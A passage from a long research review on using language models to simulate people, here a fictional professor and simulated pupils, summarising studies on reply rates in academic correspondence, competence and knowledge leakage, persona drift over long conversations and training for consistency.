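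Forcing the models to choose revealed preferences that the pilot couldn't show, but it also created a situation that professors rarely face. A professor can email the same PDF to two people, for example. The design would suit PhD admissions better than the three resources it tested, because PhD places are scarce. The prompts also gave the models almost no information about the requests themselves. The results therefore show which cues a model relies on when two requests are otherwise identical, but not whether nationality would still matter if only one applicant had read the professor's work.

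### What real academics do with such requests

The idea for the gatekeeping study came from a field experiment by Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*. They emailed the researchers who wrote 18,000 paywalled articles, posing as a student who needed the paper for a literature review. The student was Karl Wagner from Germany, Oluwasen Adeyemi from Nigeria or Faisal Malik from Pakistan, and claimed to attend one of three American universities. The email was short and polite and asked only for a PDF.

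According to tracking software, recipients opened 9,850 of the emails. After removing automatic replies, the researchers counted 1,878 replies, or 10% of the emails sent and 19% of those opened. The reply rate was 14.8% for Wagner, 11.4% for Adeyemi and 10.8% for Malik. These three rates appear to be based on 15,200 emails, not the full 18,000. The student's university and reason for asking made no significant difference. Of the academics who replied, 88.9% sent the paper or otherwise gave access, and this share was about the same for all three senders.

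In a second experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote to 11,840 authors whose articles promised data on request. The supposed sender was a German, Nigerian or Pakistani student about to start a PhD. When he was joining New York University, the reply rate was 10.8% for the German, 10.1% for the Nigerian and 9.6% for the Pakistani student, differences small enough to be chance. When the Pakistani student was joining a university in Lahore instead, the rate fell to 7.6%, a significant drop. About 86% of replies were positive. Some of the other authors who replied asked for the student's credentials or wanted his supervisor to make the request. A few offered the data in exchange for co-authorship, and one demanded $1,000 in cryptocurrency.

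Reply rates can be much higher than this. Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023), in *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, also asked for data from authors who had promised it, and 884 of 1,634 (54%) replied. The researchers sent a reminder after a week, used email accounts they had kept active for months to avoid spam filters, and checked each article's promise by hand. Any of these differences could have raised the rate. But only 226 authors (14% of those contacted) shared their data or said they were willing to.

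*What Happens Before?* (Milkman, Akinola and Chugh, 2015) reports the closest real counterpart to Georgia's email. In 2010, the researchers emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities, posing as a prospective doctoral student who admired the professor's research and wanted ten minutes to discuss it, either that day or the following Monday. About 67% of the emails received a reply. When the meeting was a week away, professors answered white men more often than all other students as a group. The experiment is now old, and a ten-minute meeting is a smaller favour than a PhD place.

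There is therefore no single real reply rate for a simulation to match. It depends on the request, on how the sender follows it up and on whether the email reaches the recipient at all. It helps to split the outcome into stages:

P(granted) = P(opened) × P(replied | opened) × P(granted | replied)

Two of the experiments report all three stages clearly.

| | Opened | Replied, if opened | Granted, if replied | Granted overall |
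|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a paper, Ibrahim and colleagues | 55% | 19% | 89% | 9% |
| Request for data, Acciai and colleagues | 72% | 75% | 26% | 14% |
| Simulated professors, pilot by AlDahoul and colleagues | always | always | 100% | 100% |

The overall rates for real academics are similar, but they arise in different ways. Most of the academics who opened a request for a paper ignored it, and those who answered nearly always agreed. A simulated professor who sends the paper is therefore writing a realistic reply, but it is unrealistic that she replies every time. Telling the model to be less helpful would make the simulation less accurate, because it would produce refusals that real professors seldom write.

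When Acciai and colleagues asked for data, most of the academics who opened the email replied, but most of the replies did not lead to data. A simulated reply that agrees to share data would usually be wrong in that case, so the description of the professor needs reasons not to share, such as unfinished work on the same data or doubts about who is asking. The pattern was different in the data experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, where no more than 24% of those who opened the email replied and most replies were positive, much as with the requests for papers.

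Part of the gap comes from the software, which in effect opens every email it passes to the model and then requires the model to write something. A builder can have the program, rather than the model, decide at random whether the professor replies, using a reply rate measured for that kind of request. Giving the model an explicit option not to reply is simpler, but nobody appears to have tested whether models would use it as often as professors do.

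AlDahoul and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the universal approval. Training may discourage models from treating people differently by nationality, and a simulated professor loses nothing by sharing. The pilot was also small, and its simulated professor had no workload like Dr. Holm's. A fuller description might well produce some refusals, but the researchers did not test one.

A simulation in which every sender receives a reply can also miss discrimination. In the experiment with paywalled papers, real academics treated the three senders differently when deciding whether to answer, but about equally once they did answer. Because the simulation leaves out that decision, equal treatment in its replies is not evidence that the simulated professor is fairer than real ones.

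The forced-choice results suggest that the large models favour people whom real academics neglect, while the small models' preference for the Global North looks more like the human pattern. This comparison is limited because the two studies varied different things. The prompts gave the models only a country, and the large models often justified choosing a poorer country by citing its lack of access to research. The students who asked for papers all claimed to be at American universities, where that reason is much weaker. The closest comparison is between the Pakistani student in New York and the one in Lahore. Real academics answered the Lahore student less often, although he probably had fewer resources. AlDahoul and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, because replying to a real email is not a choice between two people.

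### Exchanges of several letters

All this evidence concerns a first request and at most one answer. No study seems to have compared simulated academic letters with real ones over several turns, or at least none is easy to find. The closest design is in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which has models play a student talking to a trainee teacher and compares each simulated reply with the real student's. The comparison covers the type of conversational move, correctness, underlying errors, mastery of the subject and linguistic features.

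The same approach would suit letters. With the writers' permission, a researcher could collect real correspondence between professors and applicants, give the model everything up to one of the professor's replies, and compare the model's reply with the real one. The comparison should cover whether the professor agrees, what conditions she sets, what she asks for next and how much she promises, but tone would need a separate check.

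The model should also write the professor's side of whole threads, with a person or another model playing the applicant. If the simulated professor promises too much in her first letter, the applicant's next message will build on that promise. A test that goes back to the real thread before every reply would miss this.

Even a good collection of threads would leave out the professors who never answered. A model that matched the threads perfectly would resemble only the professors who reply, so the builder would still need a measured reply rate to account for the others.

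## Getting the level of competence right

When a simulated professor does answer, her letter should show what someone in her position knows and no more. A model that could pass a hydrology exam may still write a hydrologist's letter with no hydrology in it, which is a failure of competence expression. The same model may show competence leakage by writing a page about neural networks in the name of an engineer who leaves such things to her collaborators. This looks like unusually good competence expression to anyone who doesn't know what the engineer knows.

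### One paragraph, written two ways

Suppose a student writes to Dr. Holm, the invented flood researcher. He wants to put forty water-level sensors in a city's storm drains and train a neural network on the readings to forecast which streets will flood. A model playing Dr. Holm could include this paragraph in its reply:

> Thank you for sharing such an exciting idea! Flood forecasting is an important topic and very close to my group's work. I have published eleven papers and would be delighted to guide you as you develop your proposal. Please feel free to send me any questions.

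It could also write this one:

> I'd move half the sensors up to the street. When we checked our drainage model against two storms, most of the misses were blocked inlets, and a sensor in the pipe can't detect those. You'd be training on drains that look fine while the road floods. I can't tell you if it's the right kind of network. Jonas does that side.

The first paragraph offers only warmth and help. Apart from the words "flood forecasting", it would suit almost any applicant. The second contains a judgement about this student's plan, a result that supports it and an acknowledged limit. The student can act on the second paragraph, and another engineer could disagree with it.

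The mention of eleven papers in the first paragraph is a weak sign of competence, because the number is in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. The number would be the same in every letter, and the student could find it on her website. A scorer who gives marks for mentioning papers and conferences, as the reference answer in the trust study partly did, rewards this copying.

The result about blocked inlets is a weakness in the second paragraph. Dr. Holm's description says how many papers she has but not what she found, so a model would have to invent a finding. The builder should add two or three results to her record. If the model replaced the last sentence with advice on how to design the network, the letter would be more impressive but less like her.

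A scorer can first ask whether the paragraph would fit equally well in a reply to another applicant. If it would, it shows little competence, however expert it sounds. The scorer should then check whether each remaining technical statement is correct and whether Dr. Holm would know it.

| | Dr. Holm would know this | Dr. Holm would not know this |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is correct | Competence expression | Competence leakage |
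| The statement is wrong | A lapse that needs an explanation | A realistic error, if people like her make it |

A judge needs to know the field to assess whether the letter is correct, and needs the simulated person's description to assess what she would know. With only the letter, the judge can't tell competence expression from leakage.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

Most recent tests suggest that telling a model it is an expert changes the style of its answers more reliably than their accuracy. This would otherwise be the easiest way to get the second kind of paragraph.

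In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open questions to GPT-4o mini with and without an expert role. A model judge scored the answers out of five without being shown which prompt had produced them. In the most elaborate version, a search and a second model picked the most suitable of 38 roles for each question. This raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 with no role to 3.92, but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.05. The answers also became longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, and a model judge may rate an answer as deeper just because it is longer.

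The role helped slightly on requests for advice and hurt on requests for explanation. A professor's letter to an applicant usually contains both advice and explanation.

Expert personas do more harm on questions with a single right answer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, the small model Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a mathematician's persona.

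Expert personas did improve scores on several open-ended tasks where format and tone matter. When the task was to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report, a writing expert's persona raised the score from 7 to 9 out of 10. The higher-scoring email included the stock line about hoping it finds the supervisor well, followed by three numbered requests. A scorer with the same preferences would mark down Dr. Holm's real manner.

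*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports milder results from a broader test, which gave expert personas to nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Accuracy improved or showed no significant change in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. At the low end, Gemma-2-27B as a narrow specialist did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

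Less expectedly, irrelevant details also affected performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models personas with only a name or a favourite colour and compared the results for the worst-performing of these personas with the results for no persona. Performance differed significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Every realistic persona has a name and other details like these, so a builder who needs correct facts should test the whole description, not just the line about expertise.

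Results can also differ within one profession. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), medical personas improved accuracy and calibration by up to about 20% on critical-care tasks but reduced them by similar amounts in primary care. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports the most favourable result, 12% to 44% higher accuracy across 20 models and seven benchmarks. Its method selects a role, tries it in different positions in the prompt and tells the model to reason step by step, so a builder shouldn't expect the same gain from one fixed line about expertise.

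Labeling a persona an expert is therefore an unreliable way to get knowledge into a letter. Supplying the persona's findings and having a specialist check the technical statements should work better. Many of the models in these tests were small or are now old. Stronger models need less help with the facts, and the more likely problem with them is that the persona knows too much.

### Simulated pupils who know too much

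Researchers have studied competence leakage mainly in simulated schoolchildren, whose knowledge is easier to specify and test than a professor's. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11, on reading comprehension. The prompt told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% correctly and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Random guessing was right only 37.8% of the time, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

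*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a model trained to be as capable as possible to act partly ignorant. The model can't forget a method on request, so it may reason like an expert and add a slip at the end. A child's wrong answers, by contrast, often follow from one mistaken idea and recur wherever that idea applies.

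In a conversation, a model has more chances to show knowledge that the person it is simulating lacks. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) analyses 130 transcripts of teachers practising on simulated pupils, each with a written profile of what they knew and misunderstood. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351. If a teacher asks how many apples are left when someone takes 30 from 325, Raphael should answer 315. The model playing him answered 295, which is correct but not what his method would produce.

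Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They use the term metacognition leakage when a simulated pupil recognises a mistake he is meant to think is correct, or learns when his profile says he won't. One such pupil, Raphael, said he had gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger.

The transcripts contain 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils and 488 violations of their profiles. Knowledge leakage accounted for 66.9% of the violations in the subtraction task, 55.4% in a fifth-grade science task about identifying a mystery powder, and 36.5% in a first-grade addition task. The figures for metacognition leakage were 12.4%, 10.7% and 7.7%. In the addition task, the two kinds together cover at most 44% of violations, so most were of other kinds, such as a pupil failing at something she can do according to her profile. Knowledge leakage may have been more frequent because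 teachers asked more questions that could prompt it.

The researchers chose only transcripts in which a human annotator had already found a violation, so the rate of about one violation for every seven utterances doesn't measure how often simulated pupils leak in general.

Xu and colleagues then retested earlier cases of leakage in the subtraction and science tasks. They asked five model configurations the question that had triggered each leak, three times under each of four protocols. The protocols differed in how much of the earlier conversation the model received and in what form. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils in both tasks, violated the profile again.

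| What the model received before replying | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's question alone, reworded if necessary | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, pasted into its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed as separate messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The question alone produced the fewest violations in four of the five configurations. A builder who tests a persona with isolated questions will therefore probably underestimate leakage. The difference may arise because a model in conversation has to keep its misconception while also responding to what the teacher wants.

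The two protocols that reused the old conversation may exaggerate the effect. The subtraction transcripts contained about five violations each, so the model may have read several of these from "Raphael" before replying and continued in the same way. The fourth protocol avoids this by having the model write all of the pupil's replies, while another model adjusts the teacher's lines where necessary. This protocol is also the closest to real use, and it still produced more violations than the single question.

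More capable models generally violated the profiles less often. The comparison put GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage, because the test consisted of questions it had already failed. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. With high effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single questions but worse under the other three protocols. Small differences may not be meaningful, since human reviewers agreed with the model judges' majority verdict only 81% of the time in a sample of about 200 replies.

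Balog and Bakken reached the opposite conclusion about capability, because their stronger models were even further from the children's scores. The prompts may explain the disagreement, though neither study tested this. The word "fifth-grader" doesn't specify what a child would get wrong, while Raphael's profile includes the faulty procedure, and stronger models tend to be better at following stated procedures.

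A simulated pupil also needs more than wrong answers to be convincing. Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored pupils simulated by GPT-3.5. The teachers complained that the simulated pupils used overly technical language, lacked emotion and were unnaturally attentive. Eight said that some of their real pupils give up or go quiet when they are stuck, which the simulated ones never did. One teacher noted that a real pupil wouldn't drop their own solution immediately.

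The simulated pupils also talked too much. They produced 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for real students in other collections of lessons and tutoring sessions. Even so, teachers had rated 79% of the original conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. The model is old and there were few interviews, but the complaints were about pupils who seemed as patient and knowledgeable as an AI assistant.

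### Limiting what a simulated person knows

Yuan and colleagues want every builder to publish an "epistemic state specification". It states what the simulated learner can use at a given moment, what causes their errors, and whether and how their knowledge changes. The proposal has five levels:

- E0: the builder specifies nothing about the learner's knowledge.
- E1: the learner has a fixed list of knowledge or errors.
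- E2: the learner's knowledge changes with their place in a curriculum.
- E3: the learner's errors follow from stated misconceptions or incomplete methods.
- E4: the builder has fitted the learner's knowledge, and how it changes, to data from real learners.

A prompt that says only "fifth-grader" is at E0, while Raphael's profile is roughly at E3. The specification makes a simulation easier to check because a judge can compare each answer with a written limit. But Yuan and colleagues present it as a theoretical proposal and did not test whether it prevents leakage.

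*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later tried a version of this, writing constraints on knowledge, reasoning and errors into the prompt, with disappointing results. On a Brazilian school-leaving exam in science, the weakest third of real students answered 22% of the questions correctly. Simulated versions of these students scored 83% with plain role-play and 81% with the constraints.

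Jiang and colleagues' own system instead has the model describe the learner in the third person from their earlier answers, then predict what the learner will do with the next question. Fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the reply, such as one sentence containing one particular error. For example, one question asks for the average speed of a pupil who walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, but the system predicted that the learner would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real learner also got the question wrong, while the role-playing models all answered 12.

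For the weakest third in the Brazilian exam, the system's accuracy was 15%, much closer to the real 22%. Most of the improvement came from predicting the learner's state for each question. Without that step, the system's average accuracy across all students rose from 38% to 80%, compared with a real average of 39%. A general description of someone's limits may therefore not be enough, because the model also has to work out how those limits apply to each question.

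In one set of tutoring conversations, the system reproduced 56.5% of the students' real errors with the same type, location and cause, about five times the best rate for role-play. But its published scores imply that only about a quarter of the errors it made there matched the student's in this way.

Another approach is to remove information before the model answers. Balog and Bakken had the model read the text in the role of a child, write down at most four facts, and answer from those facts alone. With Llama-3.3-70B, this cut the gap between real and simulated average scores from 28 percentage points to 4. The simulated pupils still didn't find the same questions hard as real pupils did. The correlation between real and simulated question difficulty was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the real sample. Dropping facts at random worked about as well as keeping those the model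 considered important, so the benefit came from having less information.

Removing information works best when the excess knowledge is in the prompt. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested characters in 480 scenes where the prompt contained something the character couldn't have heard or understood. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. In 11 open models, characters revealed speech in a language they didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above. When asked separately, most of the models could correctly say what the character had perceived.

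In the main test, five of six proprietary models rarely leaked knowledge that the character should not have had. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked at 26 points when the character did not know the language being spoken. More reasoning effort reduced this to 3. The low leakage was fragile, however. Changing the prompt's layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage from 0 to 21 points for speech the character had not heard. Giving the model only what the character could observe stopped the leaks.

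For academic letters, this means a program simulating both sides shouldn't give the model playing Dr. Holm the student's private description. Zhang also found that models leaked nearly as much when they wrote a character's line as the scene's author as when they played the character. So the third-person view probably didn't make Jiang and colleagues' system work, at least not without the explicit prediction.

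Knowledge the model acquired in training is harder to withhold. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests having a second model estimate the probability that a person with a given background would know a fact, and accepting the reply with that probability. The idea is still exploratory. For Dr. Holm, such a check could catch a correct but unlikely paragraph about neural networks before the letter went out.

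With enough data, builders can train the limits into the model. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people writing in English as a second language and 15 mathematics students. They first trained one model per subject on records from many learners, such as 100,000 records from 100 chess players. They then trained a separate copy on each individual's records, about 1,000 for a chess player but only 73 for a writer. The first stage teaches the model common mistakes that one person's records are too few to reveal.

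| Chess | Matches the player's own moves | Adopts the recommended move after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, playing the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, a model of human chess moves | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The first column measures fidelity, and the trained simulators also beat GPT-5.4 on it in writing and mathematics. The second column counts the tutor's recommended move as correct, rather than what the real player did next. A pupil who accepts 91% of corrections may be useful for training a tutor, which is what Yang and colleagues want. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the profile told Raphael not to learn, so accepting corrections that readily would count as leakage. A builder has to decide whether the persona should learn during the exchange before measuring how well it learns.

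### From pupils to applicants and academics

The basic problem should also arise with adults, because the model can still answer questions that the person could not. The tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues also included personas with different levels of education and fields of expertise. Each step up in education, from uneducated to graduate, raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Each step from an unrelated field towards the subject of the question added 0.2 points. Telling a model that it is an expert in history therefore hardly changes its accuracy on physics questions, and the job title "civil engineer" won't stop a simulated Dr. Holm from giving fluent advice on machine learning. An explicit limit on what the persona knows might have more effect, since the prompts in these tests didn't include one.

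The leakage rates do not carry over to simulated doctoral applicants, whose weaknesses are harder to predict than Raphael's. His subtraction follows a known rule, so anyone can calculate his next wrong answer. An applicant may not have read the paper that makes her idea redundant, or may plan to fit three years of fieldwork into one summer. Nobody appears to have collected such mistakes on the scale that training like StudentSim's would require.

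The model's own competence may leak into a simulated applicant most clearly when she responds to criticism. A professor hints that the sample looks small, and she immediately names the statistical problem and sends back a repaired design. Yuan and colleagues warn that teachers who practise on simulated pupils who respond this way may learn poor habits, because a hint seems to be enough. A new supervisor rehearsing a difficult meeting would run the same risk.

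*Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), is the closest of these studies to university correspondence. It simulated students with study problems for academic advisers. In one example, a student seemed active and motivated in conversation, which didn't match her profile. Human experts gave her 4 out of 10, while a model judge had scored the same profile 7 because it accepted her explanations. None of the experts' preferred students were among the five that the model judge first ranked highest. A model that judges by an AI assistant's standards may fail to notice that a simulated student is behaving like an assistant.

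Leakage should be hardest to see within a junior academic's own field, where she and the model both know a great deal, so it is easier to test for leakage just outside that field. A builder can ask Dr. Holm which kind of network to use, or whether a visa will arrive by September, and count how often she answers instead of passing the question on. The results from Xu and colleagues suggest asking such questions in the middle of a correspondence as well as in a first email. The test should also include questions about drainage that she ought to answer, because otherwise a model that declines every question would pass.

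## Keeping the same person over many messages

A simulated professor can be convincing in her first letter but sound like someone else by the fifth. Her earlier replies are part of the text the model continues, so if the first was too warm, the next is likely to be warm as well. Competence leakage can also increase as the context grows, for the same reason.

The description also makes up less and less of the input. If it has D words and each letter has about L, its share of the input when the model writes message n is

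D / (D + (n − 1)L).

With a 350-word description and 150-word letters, the description makes up 70% of the context at message 2 and 21% at message 10. This share is only a rough guide to the description's influence, because a model doesn't weigh every word equally. But experiments have found that models drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds.

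Newer models drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested how well 23 models kept their default assistant character during long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and at least one hardly at all. Software often shortens a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, but this did not reliably undo the drift.

### Which changes are faults

Real people also change over a correspondence. In *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025), ten young Americans each exchanged messages with two partners for about three weeks. Their conversations became more intimate over time, and some participants behaved quite differently with each partner. Conversations written by models tended to start intimate and to contain too much empathy. When a model had to continue a participant's side, giving it more of the earlier conversation did not improve the imitation.

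A change is therefore a fault only if nothing in the correspondence, or in the time that has passed, would have caused it in the real person. Dr. Holm's letters could change in any of these ways:

| Change in Dr. Holm's letters | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Her replies grow longer and more encouraging, although the student has told her nothing new | Persona drift |
| She has one PhD student in message 2 and three in message 8 | Contradiction |
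| She thanks the applicant for considering her application | Swapped roles |
| She turned the applicant down because he had to start in January, and reconsiders when he can start in September | Justified change |
| She starts using his first name after a few letters | Justified change |

Role swaps are mainly a risk in simulations where models write both sides. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate as customer and seller over cars, hotel rooms or business supplies. In one example, the customer began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Swaps occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. They began at turn 7.6 on average, though few conversations lasted much longer.

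Simulated customers swapped roles more often than simulated sellers, perhaps because chat assistants learn to speak for a business. If so, a simulated applicant is more likely to swap roles than a simulated professor, and may start offering the professor help. However, swaps were rarer between simulated doctors and patients, and most models made none in those conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helped both stay in role. A professor has similar authority over an applicant, but the experiment did not include such a pair.

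Even when the customer was explicitly told to represent only the customer's interests, Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped roles in about two-thirds of conversations. Requiring each reply to state the writer's role in a separate field worked better, cutting the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested. This field is easy to add to a simulated correspondence, because the program can remove it before passing the letter on.

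### Measuring drift in simulated students

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, measured drift in simulated students with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). ADHD suits this test because psychologists have matching questionnaires for the person and for an observer. Five models received descriptions of students with high, moderate or low symptoms. Each simulated student filled in a questionnaire, and three model judges, which were not shown the description, rated the student's symptoms from what it had written. Both methods scored symptoms from 0 to 36.

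In the first experiment, each student wrote one account of a school day. There were 4,962 accounts in total, including those from a workplace version of the experiment. Strong symptoms were easier to reproduce than moderate ones. The standard deviation of the students' own scores was 1.8 points for strong symptoms and 5.0 for moderate ones, and the judges' scores showed a similar difference. These figures combine variation between runs, models and prompt wordings. Real people with moderate symptoms also vary a lot, so the wider spread may be partly realistic.

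The second experiment used 3,952 conversations of nine exchanges each, with measurements after every third exchange. The simulated student filled in each questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so the questions could not affect later exchanges. In the open version, a model playing a friend asked about the school day. In the scripted version, the student received nine prepared messages about lectures, group work and homework. The table shows the change in scores from the first to the last measurement in the school setting.

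| Change in symptom score (0–36) | High symptoms | Moderate symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own answers, open conversation | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Student's own answers, scripted conversation | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Judges' ratings, open conversation | −4.0 | −2.8 |
| Judges' ratings, scripted conversation | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the open conversations, the students continued to report their symptoms while showing fewer of them. Scripting reduced the judged decline for high symptoms by 97%. This does not prove that scripting preserved the persona, because the judges could rate only the symptoms that came up. An open conversation may move on to subjects where inattention doesn't show, while the scripted questions kept returning to situations where it does. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible explanation.

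The gap between the two measures also limits a convenient check on a persona. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model fixed questions about the persona before each turn, in a separate call that doesn't affect the conversation, and measures how far the answers have moved from the original ones. This can reveal a forgotten fact but may miss a change in behaviour, because a simulated Dr. Holm could still describe herself as busy and brief while writing page-long letters.

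The subject of a conversation may also affect how well a model stays in character. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects and tracked the model's internal activity. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked whether AI systems are self-aware. The study didn't assign the model a persona, but the result is a reason to include some letters in which a student confides a personal difficulty.

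### Correcting drift during the conversation

Several of the same researchers then tried to prevent the drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations between a student with ADHD and a friend, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two open models playing the student. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. Four model judges rated every block of four messages on 18 symptoms, giving each block a total score between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, leaving few visible symptoms by the end.

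The researchers tested three kinds of text that a program could insert before the student's next reply:

- the full description again;
- a two-sentence reminder to remember the persona and continue in a way that reflects it;
- a tailored instruction of two to four sentences. A second model wrote it after comparing the student's recent symptoms with those at the start, and it told the student which behaviour to show more or less of.

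The text disappeared after that one reply, and the friend never received it. In some conversations, the program inserted the text after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, the program checked the score after every fourth message from 8 to 24 and inserted the text only if the score had moved by more than about four points. The tailored instruction was tested only with this score-based timing.

| Inserted text | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline after message 8 |
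|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | When the score had moved | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When the score had moved | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | When the score had moved | 18.9 | 87% |

All groups started between 26 and 28. Repeating the description worked somewhat better than the reminder, which had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms. Waiting for drift to appear gave no significant overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and the program usually had to insert the fixed texts four or five times instead of three.

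The tailored instruction worked best, but the 87% figure covers only the period after message 8. According to the fitted rates, these students lost about six of their eight points before the first instruction could take effect. In a ten-message exchange, a correction after message 8 can improve only the last reply. The obvious next step is to correct earlier, which the study did not test.

The scoring also favored the instruction, because the second model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. That model may have restored those symptoms without making the student more convincing overall. Leins and colleagues treat this part of their study as exploratory.

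In a simulated correspondence, a second model could compare Dr. Holm's latest letter with her description and write, for example, "Your last reply was too long and offered a call you have no time for. Keep this one to four lines." The second model also needs the student's letters, or it might correct Dr. Holm for changing her mind when she had good reason to.

### Training a model to be consistent

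A developer who can change the model's weights can reward consistency directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* for simulated patients, students and casual conversation partners. Without this training, a depressed patient might become cheerful after a few turns, and a teacher could easily talk a student out of their preferred way of learning.

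They measured consistency in three ways. Let P be the description, r₁ … r_T the persona's replies, and J a model judge that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if not. Consistency with the description is

(1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ),

which is the share of replies that fit the description. Consistency between replies is

(1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T.

A reply scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier reply, because the score is a minimum. For the third measure, a model uses the conversation so far to answer questions about the persona, and the judge compares these answers with ones taken from the description.

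The measures can give very different results. In casual conversation, an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.99 for consistency between replies but only 0.62 for consistency with the description of the person it was simulating. It rarely contradicted itself, but more than a third of its replies did not fit the description.

Abdulhai and colleagues used the first measure as a training reward. After each reply, the judge scored how well it fit the description, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changed the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The model received the whole conversation each time, so it could learn to stay in character late in an exchange. Consistency with the description rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it remained high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

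A small human evaluation supported these gains, but the main test used the same measure as the training. The researchers warn that their reward may penalise justified changes. If a model trained this way played Dr. Holm, it might keep refusing the applicant after he had removed her only objection.

In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) gave the trained model a harder test, modelled on interrogation. They asked 63 real people and ten personas from each of eight systems 50 questions each, most of which followed up on earlier answers. A separate model checked factual claims against the web, and the interviewer repeated the first ten questions at the end.

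The model trained by Abdulhai and colleagues rarely contradicted itself, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no contradictions, compared with 0.94 for real people. But it gave a proper answer only 20% of the time, compared with 86% for people, and many of its replies had nothing to do with the question. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model is small, its training covered other kinds of conversation, and five of the other systems ran on the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Still, it shows why a consistency score should be paired with a measure of whether the persona answers the question.

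Kim and colleagues also found contradictions that comparing replies in pairs would miss. One persona named her spouse, later mentioned that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of her marriage. The contradiction appears only when all three statements are considered together.

### Why fitting the description is not enough

Many different people could fit the same description. If the model playing Dr. Holm answered every letter with "I can fund one student, from September", it would be perfectly consistent but useless as a simulation. A polite assistant given the facts about her would also score well on consistency. The description doesn't determine which reply she would write, so the comparison has to include letters by real people.

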